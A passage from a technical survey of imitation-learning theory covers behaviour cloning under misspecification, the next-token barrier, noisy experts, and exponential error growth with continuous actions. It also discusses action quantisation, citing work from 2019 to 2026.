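To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate expert networks on tasks whose length they could vary. The learner started from random weights but had the same network design as the expert, so the problem was realisable. They scaled the scores so that longer runs did not score higher, and tried horizons of 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and 50 to 300 on the Atari game BeamRider. For a given number of demonstrations, the walker's execution error was about the same at every length. In BeamRider it fell slightly as the runs got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

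The other two tasks fit the prediction less well. In a game where a car dodges obstacles, the error rose slightly with the horizon. In the language task, where a small GPT-2 model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the error clearly rose with the number of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself getting harder, which would raise ln |Π|. As evidence, they report that the expert networks' weights grew with the horizon, a lot for the brackets and a little for the car. Weight size is an indirect measure of complexity, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

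The experiments do not show that the choice of loss matters much for performance. Squared error did about as well as the logarithmic loss on the walker and the car, but it failed to train on BeamRider, possibly for numerical reasons. On the walker, though, validation loss predicted a policy's score better when training used the logarithmic loss.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not explain the walker's results. The walker's actions are continuous, and the expert always took the mean of its Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian policy almost never produces exactly that value, so the true D² is at its maximum of 2 and the bound is uninformative. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither the logarithmic loss nor counting disagreements is enough for deterministic experts with continuous actions.

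The theorem also guarantees only that the learner matches whoever produced the demonstrations, mistakes included. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who makes a random slip with probability η at each step and a learner that must do as well as the expert would without slips. If the learner has only demonstrations, the number it needs grows like (1 − η)^(−H) in the worst case. With η = 5%, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations and 0.004% of 200-step demonstrations contain no slips. If the learner can ask the same expert what to do in the states it reaches itself, the number of runs it needs grows no faster than H². In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, their interactive method did much better than behaviour cloning when the expert was noisy and about as well when it was not.

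Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, ran a similar comparison without added noise. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning on number puzzles and mathematics problems, then used it as the expert. A copy of the original model learned from this expert either by behaviour cloning on its answers or by *on-policy distillation*, in which the learner writes its own answers and is corrected using the expert's probabilities. Behaviour cloning matched the expert on all three tasks, and distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. When they switched to an expert that the learner's network could not represent, behaviour cloning fell well short of it.

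## 2025–2026: When the model cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the policy set contains the expert. Long before that result, researchers had seen cloned policies with very low held-out error fail as soon as they acted alone, and they disagreed about the cause.

### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, the other only the windscreen. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road this fails, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The second network has less information and drives better. In the first case,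 the policy has mistaken an effect of the expert's action for its cause.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in five simulated tasks. Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out loss and the score.

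The proposed remedy is a single network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. The algorithm tries different subsets in the environment and learns from the total reward which inputs to keep. On two control tasks, it found the right inputs within tens of runs. Another version queries an expert instead of using the reward. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger on the same two tasks, but did not work on the video games. The method depends on each input being either a cause of the expert's actions or irrelevant, so a camera image first has to be converted into separate variables of this kind.

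*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the name "copycat problem" for a widespread form of this failure in which the learner repeats the previous action. When a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, with ten decisions a second, the driver's action changes once in about 300 steps. A policy that always repeats the last action is wrong on only 0.33% of those steps, but if it controlled the car, it would never move off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, point out that training favours copying whenever such changes are rarer than the prediction errors of the best driving policy available to the learner. They therefore give the moments of change more weight in training, which improved results in a driving simulator and on three simulated robots.

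### Covariate shift as the explanation

Spencer and colleagues replied that these failures are ordinary covariate shift. They found no confounder (an unobserved factor that affects both the input and the action) in the experiments, because the learner could see everything relevant. The dashboard light is still off when the driver first brakes, so a policy that relies on it must be wrong at that moment. Behaviour cloning would reject such a policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy set that contained the expert. They conclude that the cause is too little data or a misspecified policy set. The policy then makes few errors, but they occur at moments when they change its later inputs.

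If the expert reacts to something the learner cannot observe, Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning can fail no matter how much data it has. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves a bound for this case that grows with H², like the classical one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a shortcut that more data would never discourage, because the controller can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying an input. It adds that, apart from querying the expert, which is resource-intensive, researchers have needed a separate fix for each form of the problem, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another form.

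### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by whether the policy set contains the expert and whether the expert's data cover the states the learner visits. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's across all states. If the learner enters a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite.

| Regime | Expert in policy set | Coverage | Bound for behaviour cloning |
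|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Falls to zero with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | C is finite | The smaller of μCHε and H²ε |
| Hard | No | C is infinite | H²ε |

If a learner visits each state at most C times as often as the expert, its error on its own states is at most Cε, where ε is its error on the expert's states. By the recoverability argument for DAgger, multiplying this by μH gives the bound in the middle row. With H = 600, ε = 0.1%, C = 5 and μ = 1, the bound is 3, compared with 360 from the quadratic formula.

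For the middle regime, they propose ALICE, a family of methods that need a simulator but no further help from the expert. The simplest version works like this:

1. The current policy drives in the simulator.
2. The algorithm estimates how much more or less often the learner visits each recorded state than the expert did.
3. It retrains the policy on the recorded demonstrations, weighted by these ratios, and repeats the process.

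If the car spends five times as long near the verge as the expert did, each recorded moment near the verge counts five times. The bound becomes μH(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios. C no longer appears, but ε is now the weighted error, which may be larger than the error on the expert's states. A misspecified policy has to make mistakes somewhere, and the weights discourage them in the states where the learner spends most of its time.

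In the hard regime, the learner visits some states that do not appear in the recordings, so there is no data there to reweight. Spencer and colleagues argue that avoiding quadratic growth in error in this regime requires an expert who can answer queries.

"Feedback in Imitation Learning" could not demonstrate ALICE's benefit on standard benchmarks because behaviour cloning already did too well. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on a simulated walker, compared with the expert's 5,496, and it came close to the expert on most of the other six tasks. The paper also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including the one on causal confusion, had reported poor results for cloning. With better optimisation and different networks, cloning did reasonably well. The paper concludes that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and calls for new ones in which the expert and learner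 use different kinds of policy and the score counts disagreements on the learner's own states.

### An error that more data cannot remove

The car in the earlier example has cameras that miss hand gestures, and more demonstrations don't change that. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance that the right action depends on a gesture, and the best policy in the set gets all of these steps wrong, then 45% of 600-step drives contain at least one mistake.

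In a realisable problem, that share would shrink roughly as 1/n, but here it stays at 45%. The average loss is 0.6 steps per drive if the learner loses one step per mistake and then immediately resumes the expert's behaviour, and 149 steps if it never recovers from its first mistake. Collecting more data reduces neither figure, but better recovery can bring the loss of 149 steps closer to 0.6.

These losses apply when training finds the best policy in the set. In a misspecified problem, training may find a much worse one, even with unlimited data.

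### The approximation ratio

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse the chosen policy can be. They use the squared Hellinger distance D² between the runs of two policies, as Foster and colleagues did, and look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ approximation ratio × D²(best policy in the set, expert) + a term that shrinks with n

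In a realisable problem, the best policy is the expert, so only the last term remains. Otherwise, the first term remains however large n becomes. In the resulting bound on execution error, the ratio appears under a square root. If D² for the best policy is 0.0001 and the ratio is 100, the part of the bound that more data cannot reduce is of order R × √0.01, or a tenth of the largest possible cost of a run.

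An invented example shows how minimising the logarithmic loss can lead to the wrong policy. One drive in 200 takes place in fog. Policy A matches the expert perfectly in clear weather, but in fog it gives the expert's action a probability of 1% at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 98% at every step in all weather. The table shows the average logarithmic loss per drive and the share of drives with at least one mistake.

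| Steps | Loss of A | Loss of B | Drives with a mistake, A | Drives with a mistake, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.02 | 0.5% | 87% |

B has the lower loss in both cases, so training selects B, although A is far better. A single foggy drive of 100 steps adds 461 to A's loss, because the loss penalises every step even though the drive had already gone wrong at the first step. B's D² is 19 times A's over 10 steps and 127 times A's over 100 steps.

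Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ratio for the logarithmic loss is at most about H × ln W/δ. W is the largest factor by which the expert's probability for any action exceeds the probability given by a policy in the set, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. In the example, W is 100. If a policy in the set gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, W is infinite and the ratio may be too.

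Two changes to training remove W and 1/δ from the ratio, but the factor H remains. If the expert's action probabilities are available, the algorithm can mix a tiny share of them into each candidate policy, which keeps W finite and leaves only its logarithm in the bound. To remove 1/δ, the algorithm can train several policies on separate parts of the data and choose among them with a more robust test.

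The more robust test, called the ρ-estimator, compares policies on whole runs. If one policy makes a recorded run x times as probable as another does, the run contributes

(1 − √x)/(1 + √x)

to the comparison, and a lower total favours the first policy. The contribution always lies between −1 and 1. When A is compared with B over 100 steps, each clear drive contributes −0.47 and each foggy one about 1. Because clear drives are 199 times as common, A wins easily. With this test, the approximation ratio is a constant that does not depend on H, and the finite-sample term is as good as for the logarithmic loss. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to avoid the extra error. But the method has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival in the whole set, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical for large policy sets.

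### The next-token barrier

Language models are usually trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), which is a form of behaviour cloning. Rohatgi and colleagues use "next-token prediction" to mean any training method that minimises a sum of single-step losses. They prove that no such method can guarantee a ratio below order H.

In the proof, the learner has a separate rule for each step and knows the expert's probabilities exactly, as if it had infinite data. It chooses the rules in order. At step h it may use its own earlier choices and everything about the expert up to that step, but not what the expert will do later, when an early choice may turn out to fit badly. The result also covers forward training, so querying the expert does not automatically avoid the barrier.

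The construction is extreme because D² for the best policy in the set is 2^(−H), or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, so multiplying it by H makes no practical difference. It is an open question whether the same barrier holds with a realistic amount of misspecification.

A method that looks at several steps together could have a smaller ratio, but it takes more computation. Rohatgi and colleagues study this trade-off for models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that certain patterns, called parities, are hard to learn from noisy examples, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant ratio, or even one that grows like a power of ln H. A ratio such as √H remains possible. The result does not apply if the learner can see the expert's probabilities.

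For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that divides the text into blocks of K tokens and learns each block as a unit. It achieves a constant ratio within each block, so the overall ratio across the H/K blocks is of order H/K.

| Method | Approximation ratio | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | About H × ln W/δ | Can be infinite |
| Logarithmic loss with both changes | About H | Needs the expert's probabilities |
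| Blocks of K tokens | About H/K | Computation grows very quickly with K |
| ρ-estimator on whole runs | Constant | Impractical for large policy sets |

Ignoring constants, with K = 10 and H = 1,000, the ratio falls from about 1,000 to about 100. For any fixed K, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with K.

### Experts who see more than the learner

Robotics researchers often create misspecification deliberately. In a simulator, an expert can read the robot's exact position and speed, which makes the expert easier to train. The learner then imitates this expert using only camera images. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *To Distill or Decide?* on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, with learners that saw the three most recent images.

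Song and colleagues varied the task length, or horizon, from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not score higher. They also divided the results by the average error in predicting the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning's shortfall still grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations. The evidence is suggestive, but it relies on comparing two studies with different tasks and training methods.

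Their theory explains when the missing information matters. In their model, each image identifies the true state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If the dynamics are deterministic, information from earlier images remains useful, and the learner soon knows where it is. For forward training with unlimited data and the last L images, the shortfall is at most of order

δ + 2H√|S| × (8δ)^(L/2)

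where the total reward of a run is at most 1. With 100 states, 600 steps and δ = 0.1%, the second term is 8.6 for three images, which is uninformative, but 0.006 for six.

Random dynamics can make the earlier images useless. In the extreme case, the state at each step is drawn independently, so only the current image helps. If the expert takes a different action in every state, the learner's chance of departing from the expert during a run is of order δH, up to a constant limit, however many images it remembers. To test this, Song and colleagues added random motor noise to the humanoid and the dog. Extra images did not help DAgger, but they sometimes helped a policy trained directly by reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning generally grew with the noise.

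Changing the expert can also reduce the misspecification. The learner is most likely to confuse states that resemble each other, and this does little harm if the expert acts similarly in them. Song and colleagues trained experts with different amounts of motor noise and had learners imitate them in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise were easier to predict than the expert trained at 0.2, and learners that copied them scored much higher on the humanoid and slightly higher on the dog. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no noise.

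### Learning costs when actions are too complicated

A driver might choose between two equally fast lanes based on the song on the radio. A self-driving car without access to the radio cannot predict this choice, but it can do just as well if it learns that the lanes are equally good. Viano and colleagues use this idea in OVI, an algorithm that needs a set of functions containing the expert's action-value function, Q^π*, but does not need a set of policies containing the expert.

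OVI queries the expert in the learner's own states. An adversary picks the candidate cost function that makes the learner look worst against the expert's answers, and the learner shifts towards actions that score better under this function. The number of queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, but it can still be large because the general bound grows as H⁵ and as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted execution error.

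Demonstrations alone are not enough for this approach. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the number of demonstrations has to grow in proportion to the number of states, even with only two candidate cost functions. A learner that matches the expert's costs with different actions may enter states the expert never visits, and the demonstrations contain no information about those states.

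They tested the idea on four simulated control tasks. The expert network had 64 units in each of its two layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64 per layer. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both performed well at 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did well even with two units per layer.

### Experts who make slips

Querying the expert can also help when the policy set contains the target policy but the available expert is a noisy version of it. Sriraman and colleagues showed that demonstrations alone are then a poor source of data, because the expert slips with probability η at each step and each slip changes the rest of the run. If the learner acts and the expert only labels the states it visits, a slip produces one wrong label and does not affect the states that follow. At η = 5%, a label at step 100 is therefore as reliable as one at step 1.

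Their algorithm, NAIL, is similar to DAgger but compares policies on whole runs. It assumes that the learner knows how the noise works:

1. Give every policy in the set equal weight.
2. Drive one run with the weighted mixture of policies, and ask the noisy expert for an action in each state.
3. For each policy, calculate how probable these answers would be if the policy were the intended one and the same noise affected it. Multiply its weight by the H-th root of that probability.
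4. After n rounds, return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

The expected D² between the result and the noise-free expert is at most of order

H/(1 − η) × √(ln |Π|/n)

so the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy grows with H². Sriraman and colleagues prove that it must grow at least in proportion to H in the worst case. The worst cases involve intended policies that are themselves random, with noise that favours their rarest actions. The noise then hides differences between policies.

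If the intended policy is deterministic, a variant called NAILGUN works without knowledge of the noise, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on H. However, the intended action must be more common than any wrong one. If the noise level is at most η, the expert gives the intended action with probability at least 1 − η. If the noise produces any particular action with probability at most ρ, each wrong action appears with probability at most ηρ. The intended action is therefore the most common if η(1 + ρ) < 1. The number of runs grows as 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))². With ρ = 0.5, this factor is 1.2 when η is 5% and 100 when η is 60%.

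### When on-policy distillation helps

These results bear on whether a student language model should learn from a teacher model by behaviour cloning or by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own answers.

Sriraman and colleagues tested both with a practical version of NAIL, which differs from standard on-policy distillation in that the student always picks its most probable token during training instead of sampling at random. In the first test, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, showing their intermediate steps. With a reliable teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and stayed wrong after its first error, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing useful even after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

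The second test used school mathematics problems, with a teacher of one billion parameters and a student of 270 million. At its normal level of randomness, the teacher solved about 60% of the problems, and all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning. Sriraman and colleagues then made the teacher's output so random that it solved none, and only one version of NAIL learned to solve any.

The result with the normal teacher is consistent with misspecification, because the student was much smaller. In 2026, Zhang, Gai and colleagues also found that cloning matched the teacher when the student's network could represent it and fell well short when it could not. There is therefore a clear case for on-policy distillation when the student is too small to copy the teacher, or when the teacher makes slips that the student should avoid. The case based on slips is weaker in practice, because the experiments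 added far more noise than an ordinary teacher has.

The theory does not yet fully cover small students. NAIL's guarantees assume that the policy set contains the noise-free expert. The next-token barrier applies to forward training, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can overcome it. OVI is one option if the student can represent the value of each possible next token. Viano and colleagues show that, for models that reason in steps before answering, OVI replaces a search over complete answers with updates to single tokens, which can save an exponential amount of computation.

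It is also unclear how much the barrier explains about models trained on general text. Perhaps no model comes close to the distribution of all internet text, in which case D² is large even for the best policy in the set. Since D² never exceeds 2, multiplying a large value by any approximation ratio gives an uninformative bound. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this setting may need a different measure of misspecification.

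## 2025–2026: Exponential error growth with continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning requires the learner to copy the expert's actions exactly on most runs. A learner can do this when it chooses among left, straight and right, but practically never when it has to output a steering angle, even if the policy set contains the expert.

### Close but never equal

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for an expert whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than that number does. With n examples, the gaps between neighbours are about 1/n wide, so a learner can interpolate with an error of about 1/n. To prove that the learner still never matches the expert exactly, they build the expert's policy from more than n waves of random strength. Each example gives one equation for these strengths, so n examples are too few to determine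 them all. The expert's action at a new point can then take any value in a continuous range, so any action the learner picks is wrong with probability 1.

The earlier bounds still hold but no longer usefully limit the learner's cost. If the learner disagrees with the expert at every step, the quadratic bound is H² and Foster and colleagues' bound is 8R, both above the largest possible cost of a run.

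The alternative is the bound based on the distance between the two actions, which includes a factor L, the most the learner's future cost can change per unit change in action. If the learner's own policy keeps the system incrementally stable, L is at most C(2 + ℓ)/(1 − ρ), where C and ρ are the stability constants and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the learner's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, L is at most 30 for a task of any length. But demonstrations alone may not be enough to determine whether the learner's policy is stable.

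### The lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of tasks in which this uncertainty is fatal. The environments are smooth and incrementally stable, with or without the expert in control, and the experts are smooth and deterministic. In this theorem, the on-expert error is the root-mean-square distance between the learner's and expert's actions, summed over the steps. Some algorithm achieves, on every task in the family,

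on-expert error ≤ c₁ × n^(−s/k)

However, for any algorithm that returns *simple* policies, at least one task in the family has

execution error ≥ c₂ × min(1.05^H × n^(−s/k), 1/(Mℓ²))

The numbers s and k describe how hard the expert is to learn. The difficult part of its policy depends on k variables and has s bounded derivatives, with s at least 2. The on-expert error shrinks as 1/n when s = k = 2, but only as 1/√n when s = 2 and k = 4.

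A policy is simple if its average action is a smooth function of the current state and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Simple policies include smooth deterministic networks and networks that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size, but not policies that use the time step or remember earlier states. M is an upper limit on the curvature of the average action, so the cap 1/(Mℓ²) is lower when M allows more curvature.

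The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for H = 100 and 17,293 for H = 200. Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps therefore requires about 131 times as many demonstrations to keep the lower bound unchanged if s = k, and 17,293 times as many if k = 2s. With the quadratic factor for discrete actions and an on-expert error that shrinks as 1/n, doubling the task would require four times as many.

The bound applies to every offline method that returns a simple policy, including behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning, and matching methods such as GAIL if they make no trial runs. Knowing the cost function or having longer demonstrations does not help. The probability of large errors doesn't shrink as n grows, so they are not confined to a few rare runs.

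### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems with two state variables, x and y, and two controls, u and v. With one of the values the construction allows, they are:

- System 1: next x = 1.25x + 0.375y + u, and next y = −0.375x + 0.5y + v
- System 2: next x = −0.9375x + 0.375y + u, and next y = 0.5y + v

Both systems settle to zero without control input. In system 1, x tends to grow by itself, but it pushes y in the opposite direction, and y pulls x back.

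Each system has its own expert, which brings x to zero in one step and halves y. Expert 1 sets u = −1.25x − 0.375y and v = 0.375x. Expert 2 sets u = 0.9375x − 0.375y and v = 0. When x is zero, both set u = −0.375y and v = 0. The demonstrations in this part of the state space all start and stay at x = 0, so they are the same in both systems.

A learner that fits them must also use u = −0.375y when x is zero, but it has to guess how to respond to x. Suppose it adds a × x to u. Each step then multiplies x by the following amounts:

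| Who acts | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | −2.19 |
| Expert 2 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Learner | 1.25 + a | a − 0.94 |

The learner stabilises system 1 only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and system 2 only if a is between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges do not overlap, so every choice of a fails in at least one system. The best compromise, a = −0.16, makes x grow by 9% per step in both. The theorem gives a more conservative rate of 5%.

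Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert. When the learner sets u = −0.375y, it cancels the effect of y on x that was keeping system 1 stable.

This growth needs an initial error, because x stays at zero if it starts there. The error comes from learning the other half of the demonstrations, which start in a separate region where the expert's action is an unknown smooth function of the state and takes the system exactly to zero. The learner can estimate that function only to within about n^(−s/k), so its action leaves x slightly away from zero. This on-expert error arises entirely at the first step, and later steps multiply it.

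If the learner knew the dynamics, it would know which system it was in and could search only among policies that stabilise that system, as Tu and colleagues proposed. The factor L would then no longer grow with the horizon, though the search might take a great deal of computation. Knowing the dynamics removes an exponential factor here, whereas it reduced a factor of H² to H^(3/2) in the finite-state problems that Rajaraman and colleagues studied.

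### Policies that are not simple

The proof assumes that the learner's policy is smooth, has the same randomness in every state, and has no memory. Dropping any one of these assumptions lets a learner avoid exponential error growth in this family of tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues explain how with a one-variable example, in which the next x is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u and the learner doesn't know which.

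A smooth deterministic policy has to respond to small deviations roughly in proportion, and one of the two systems then multiplies x by at least 1.1 in size at every step. A deviation of one millionth reaches 1 after 145 steps. These policies do better:

- A policy that depends on the time step can alternate between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. One of them cancels the deviation, so it is gone after two steps.
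- A policy with memory can watch what happens in one step, work out the sign and then cancel the deviation.
- A policy that is not smooth can switch between the two responses in ever narrower bands around zero. If the response in one band is wrong, x soon grows into a band where the other response applies.
- A random policy can toss a coin between the two responses at each step.

With the coin, x has a 50% chance of becoming zero at each step and otherwise grows by a factor of 2.2. If the error is capped at 1, a starting deviation of one millionth gives an average error of at most about five millionths at any step. Large deviations happen only after a long run of wrong guesses.

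Simchowitz and colleagues therefore prove a weaker lower bound, using the root-mean-square cost, for a broad class of random policies with a smooth average action. If ε is the on-expert error, the execution error grows by 5% per step only until it reaches about ε^(1−c), where c is a small positive number that depends on the noise. More data reduce this ceiling, but more slowly than they reduce ε. The coin-tossing strategy rules out a fundamentally stronger bound from the same tasks.

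None of these strategies is enough if the environment can be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the execution error is of order 2^H × n^(−s/k), up to a constant cap, for every offline method and every kind of policy. With an on-expert error of one millionth, the execution error reaches the cap within 20 steps. Each step in these tasks rotates the deviation in an unknown direction and stretches it. When there are many state variables, any push the learner chooses is almost perpendicular to the deviation, so it cancels almost none of it. The number of variables must grow with the logarithm of the horizon H, and the theorem requires 43 for H = 100.

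### Demonstrations that vary in every direction

The two-system example would fall apart if a few demonstrations started with a small nonzero x. They would show how the expert responds to x and what the system does next. Simchowitz and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee for plain behaviour cloning. They call the expert's states *well-spread* if their probability density changes only gradually within some convex region, and the expert rarely comes near the edge of that region. If p is the probability that it does, the execution error is at most of order

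H × (on-expert error + √p)

multiplied by factors for the number of state variables, the smoothness of the policies and the stability of the system under the expert. The environment may be unstable without the expert.

The proof works because the data surround the expert's usual path. A policy that responds wrongly to a small deviation makes errors in some of the recorded states, so a small on-expert error also limits the error nearby. *TaSIL* limited the nearby error by matching the expert's derivatives.

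The theorem assumes a deterministic expert and deterministic dynamics, so the variety can come only from the starting points. If the expert uses the same rule at every step, it should be enough for the states pooled across all steps to be well-spread. Simchowitz and colleagues expect the argument to extend to DART, which deliberately adds noise to the expert's actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops a theory of such noise.

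*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) gives an example in which the demonstrations miss a direction where errors grow. The expert applies an electric field to cancel the plasma's own. Every demonstration starts with a ripple of a single wavelength, and the expert's runs never contain any other. Without control, the plasma also amplifies a ripple of half that wavelength. A policy can copy the expert on the first ripple, add a tiny constant push in the shape of the second, and never correct the second ripple. That ripple then grows a thousandfold in about 27 units of time, however small the push.

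Xia and colleagues contrast this with linear systems that have finitely many variables, where a small enough cloning error guarantees stability if the expert's states vary in every direction. They chose the bad plasma policy by hand, so their result, like the junction example, does not prove that training would produce such a policy. They also prove that a small error on the learner's own states limits the growth to a polynomial in time. Their version of DAgger kept a simulated plasma stable for longer than behaviour cloning did.

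### Simulations and robot benchmarks

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a slightly milder version of system 1 with four state variables. Each method learned from 8,192 demonstrations and then ran for up to 32 steps. They recorded the largest deviation in x, which the expert keeps at zero.

With ordinary behaviour cloning, the deviation grew quickly with the number of steps. It also increased during training while the validation loss fell. A policy that generates its actions with a diffusion model did better, as did Block and colleagues' method of adding noise to the states. Diffusion policies that predicted action chunks of four or eight steps did better still, and their error did not grow exponentially. Within a chunk, the learner does not react to the state, so it cannot disturb an environment that is stable by itself.

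Random actions beat every learned policy over the longer runs. The test measures only the drift in x, which a policy can keep small without imitating anything. The result is good evidence that the learner's own reactions cause the instability, but it is not a basis for ranking the methods for practical use.

A later study involving Simchowitz and Pfrommer suggests that diffusion's advantage is less general than it seemed. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks. With the same network design, the two performed about equally well on most tasks. Flow was clearly better only on a few tasks that need high precision. In one of these, hanging up a tool, flow succeeded in 78% of runs and regression in 58%.

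State-dependent randomness, which makes the coin-tossing policy work, does not explain that difference. When Pan and colleagues removed the randomness from the flow policy's actions, its success on the tool task fell only from 80% to 78%. A deterministic policy that corrects its own first guess performed about as well as flow if training added noise to that guess. The network design and the length of the action chunks mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

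Diffusion policies can also represent several correct actions for the same situation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found few such situations in standard robot simulations, where deterministic regression remained competitive.

### Rounding actions to a finite set

Many robot models round each control to one of a limited number of values, so that the kind of network used for language can predict it. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie analyse how this *quantisation* affects the guarantees. If steering commands between −1 and 1 are divided into 200 equal bins and each is rounded to the middle of its bin, the rounding error ε_q is at most 0.005.

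With rounding, the learner can again match the expert exactly by giving the expert's rounded action a probability of 100%, so the squared Hellinger distance between the rounded policies can shrink as the data grow. The logarithmic loss then has its usual guarantee, but only for predicting rounded actions. The expert applied exact actions when the states were recorded, whereas the learner applies rounded ones, and more demonstrations do not remove this difference.

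For an expert whose rounded actions are random, the resulting bound is of order

H × √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² × ε_q

The second term arises as follows:

1. Each applied action is off by about ε_q.
2. If the environment is incrementally stable, these errors move the state by at most about G × ε_q, however long the run has lasted.
3. If the policy is smooth enough, it is unlikely to choose a different action in the shifted state than in the expert's state. The probability is at most κ × G × ε_q, where κ measures how quickly the action probabilities change with the state.
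4. Over H steps, the chance of at least one different choice is at most H × κ × G × ε_q, and each such departure can cost up to H.

The growth is quadratic instead of exponential, but a useful bound can require very small bins. With H = 100, G = 10 and κ = 1, keeping the second term below 1 requires a rounding error of 0.00001, or 100,000 bins.

The argument needs both conditions. Without stability, the small errors in step 2 can build up. The smoothness in step 3 is stricter than the smoothness of a simple policy, because it applies to the probabilities of actions rather than their average. A network with fixed Gaussian noise satisfies it, but the noise counts as on-expert error, so the network is still subject to the exponential lower bound.

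A deterministic policy can't satisfy the condition unless its action is constant, because otherwise its rounded action jumps from one bin to the next at some point. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed version that ignores changes of a few multiples of ε_q. Equal bins meet this version if the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state. If the environment turns an action error of ε_q into a deviation of at most 10 × ε_q, the expert's action must change by less than 0.1 per unit of deviation. When the relaxed condition holds, the H² term disappears, leaving an error of order H × (ln(|Π|/δ)/n + ε_q) when G is treated as a constant. The experts in the two-system example react about ten times too strongly for this result to apply.

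Some robot models learn their rounding scheme from data instead of using equal bins. Such a scheme may have a tiny average error ε_q on the expert's actions but round badly just off the expert's path. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth, deterministic expert in which the execution error is proportional to H however small ε_q is. In a version with random disturbances, the execution error is of order H/ln(1/ε_q), so reducing ε_q from a thousandth to a millionth only halves the execution error. They therefore recommend equal bins, especially when the expert is deterministic.

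Cao and Xie also propose a method that does not need the smoothness condition. The learner fits both a policy and a model of the environment. It observes the real starting state, simulates a full run in the model, and then carries out the simulated actions in the real environment without observing the state again. The policy therefore reacts only to simulated states, which stay close to the expert's if the model is good. Rounding errors then affect the real state only through the stable environment, and their contribution falls from H² × ε_q to H × ε_q. They prove that this is the best possible dependence on the rounding error for offline methods that learn each step's rule without using data from later steps.

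The method needs a set of models that contains the true dynamics under the rounded actions. Learning to predict a whole run may also take far more data than learning the policy. Cao and Xie suggest simulating only a short stretch at a time, which would make the method similar to action chunking.

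## 2025–2026: Executing actions in chunks and adding noise to demonstrations

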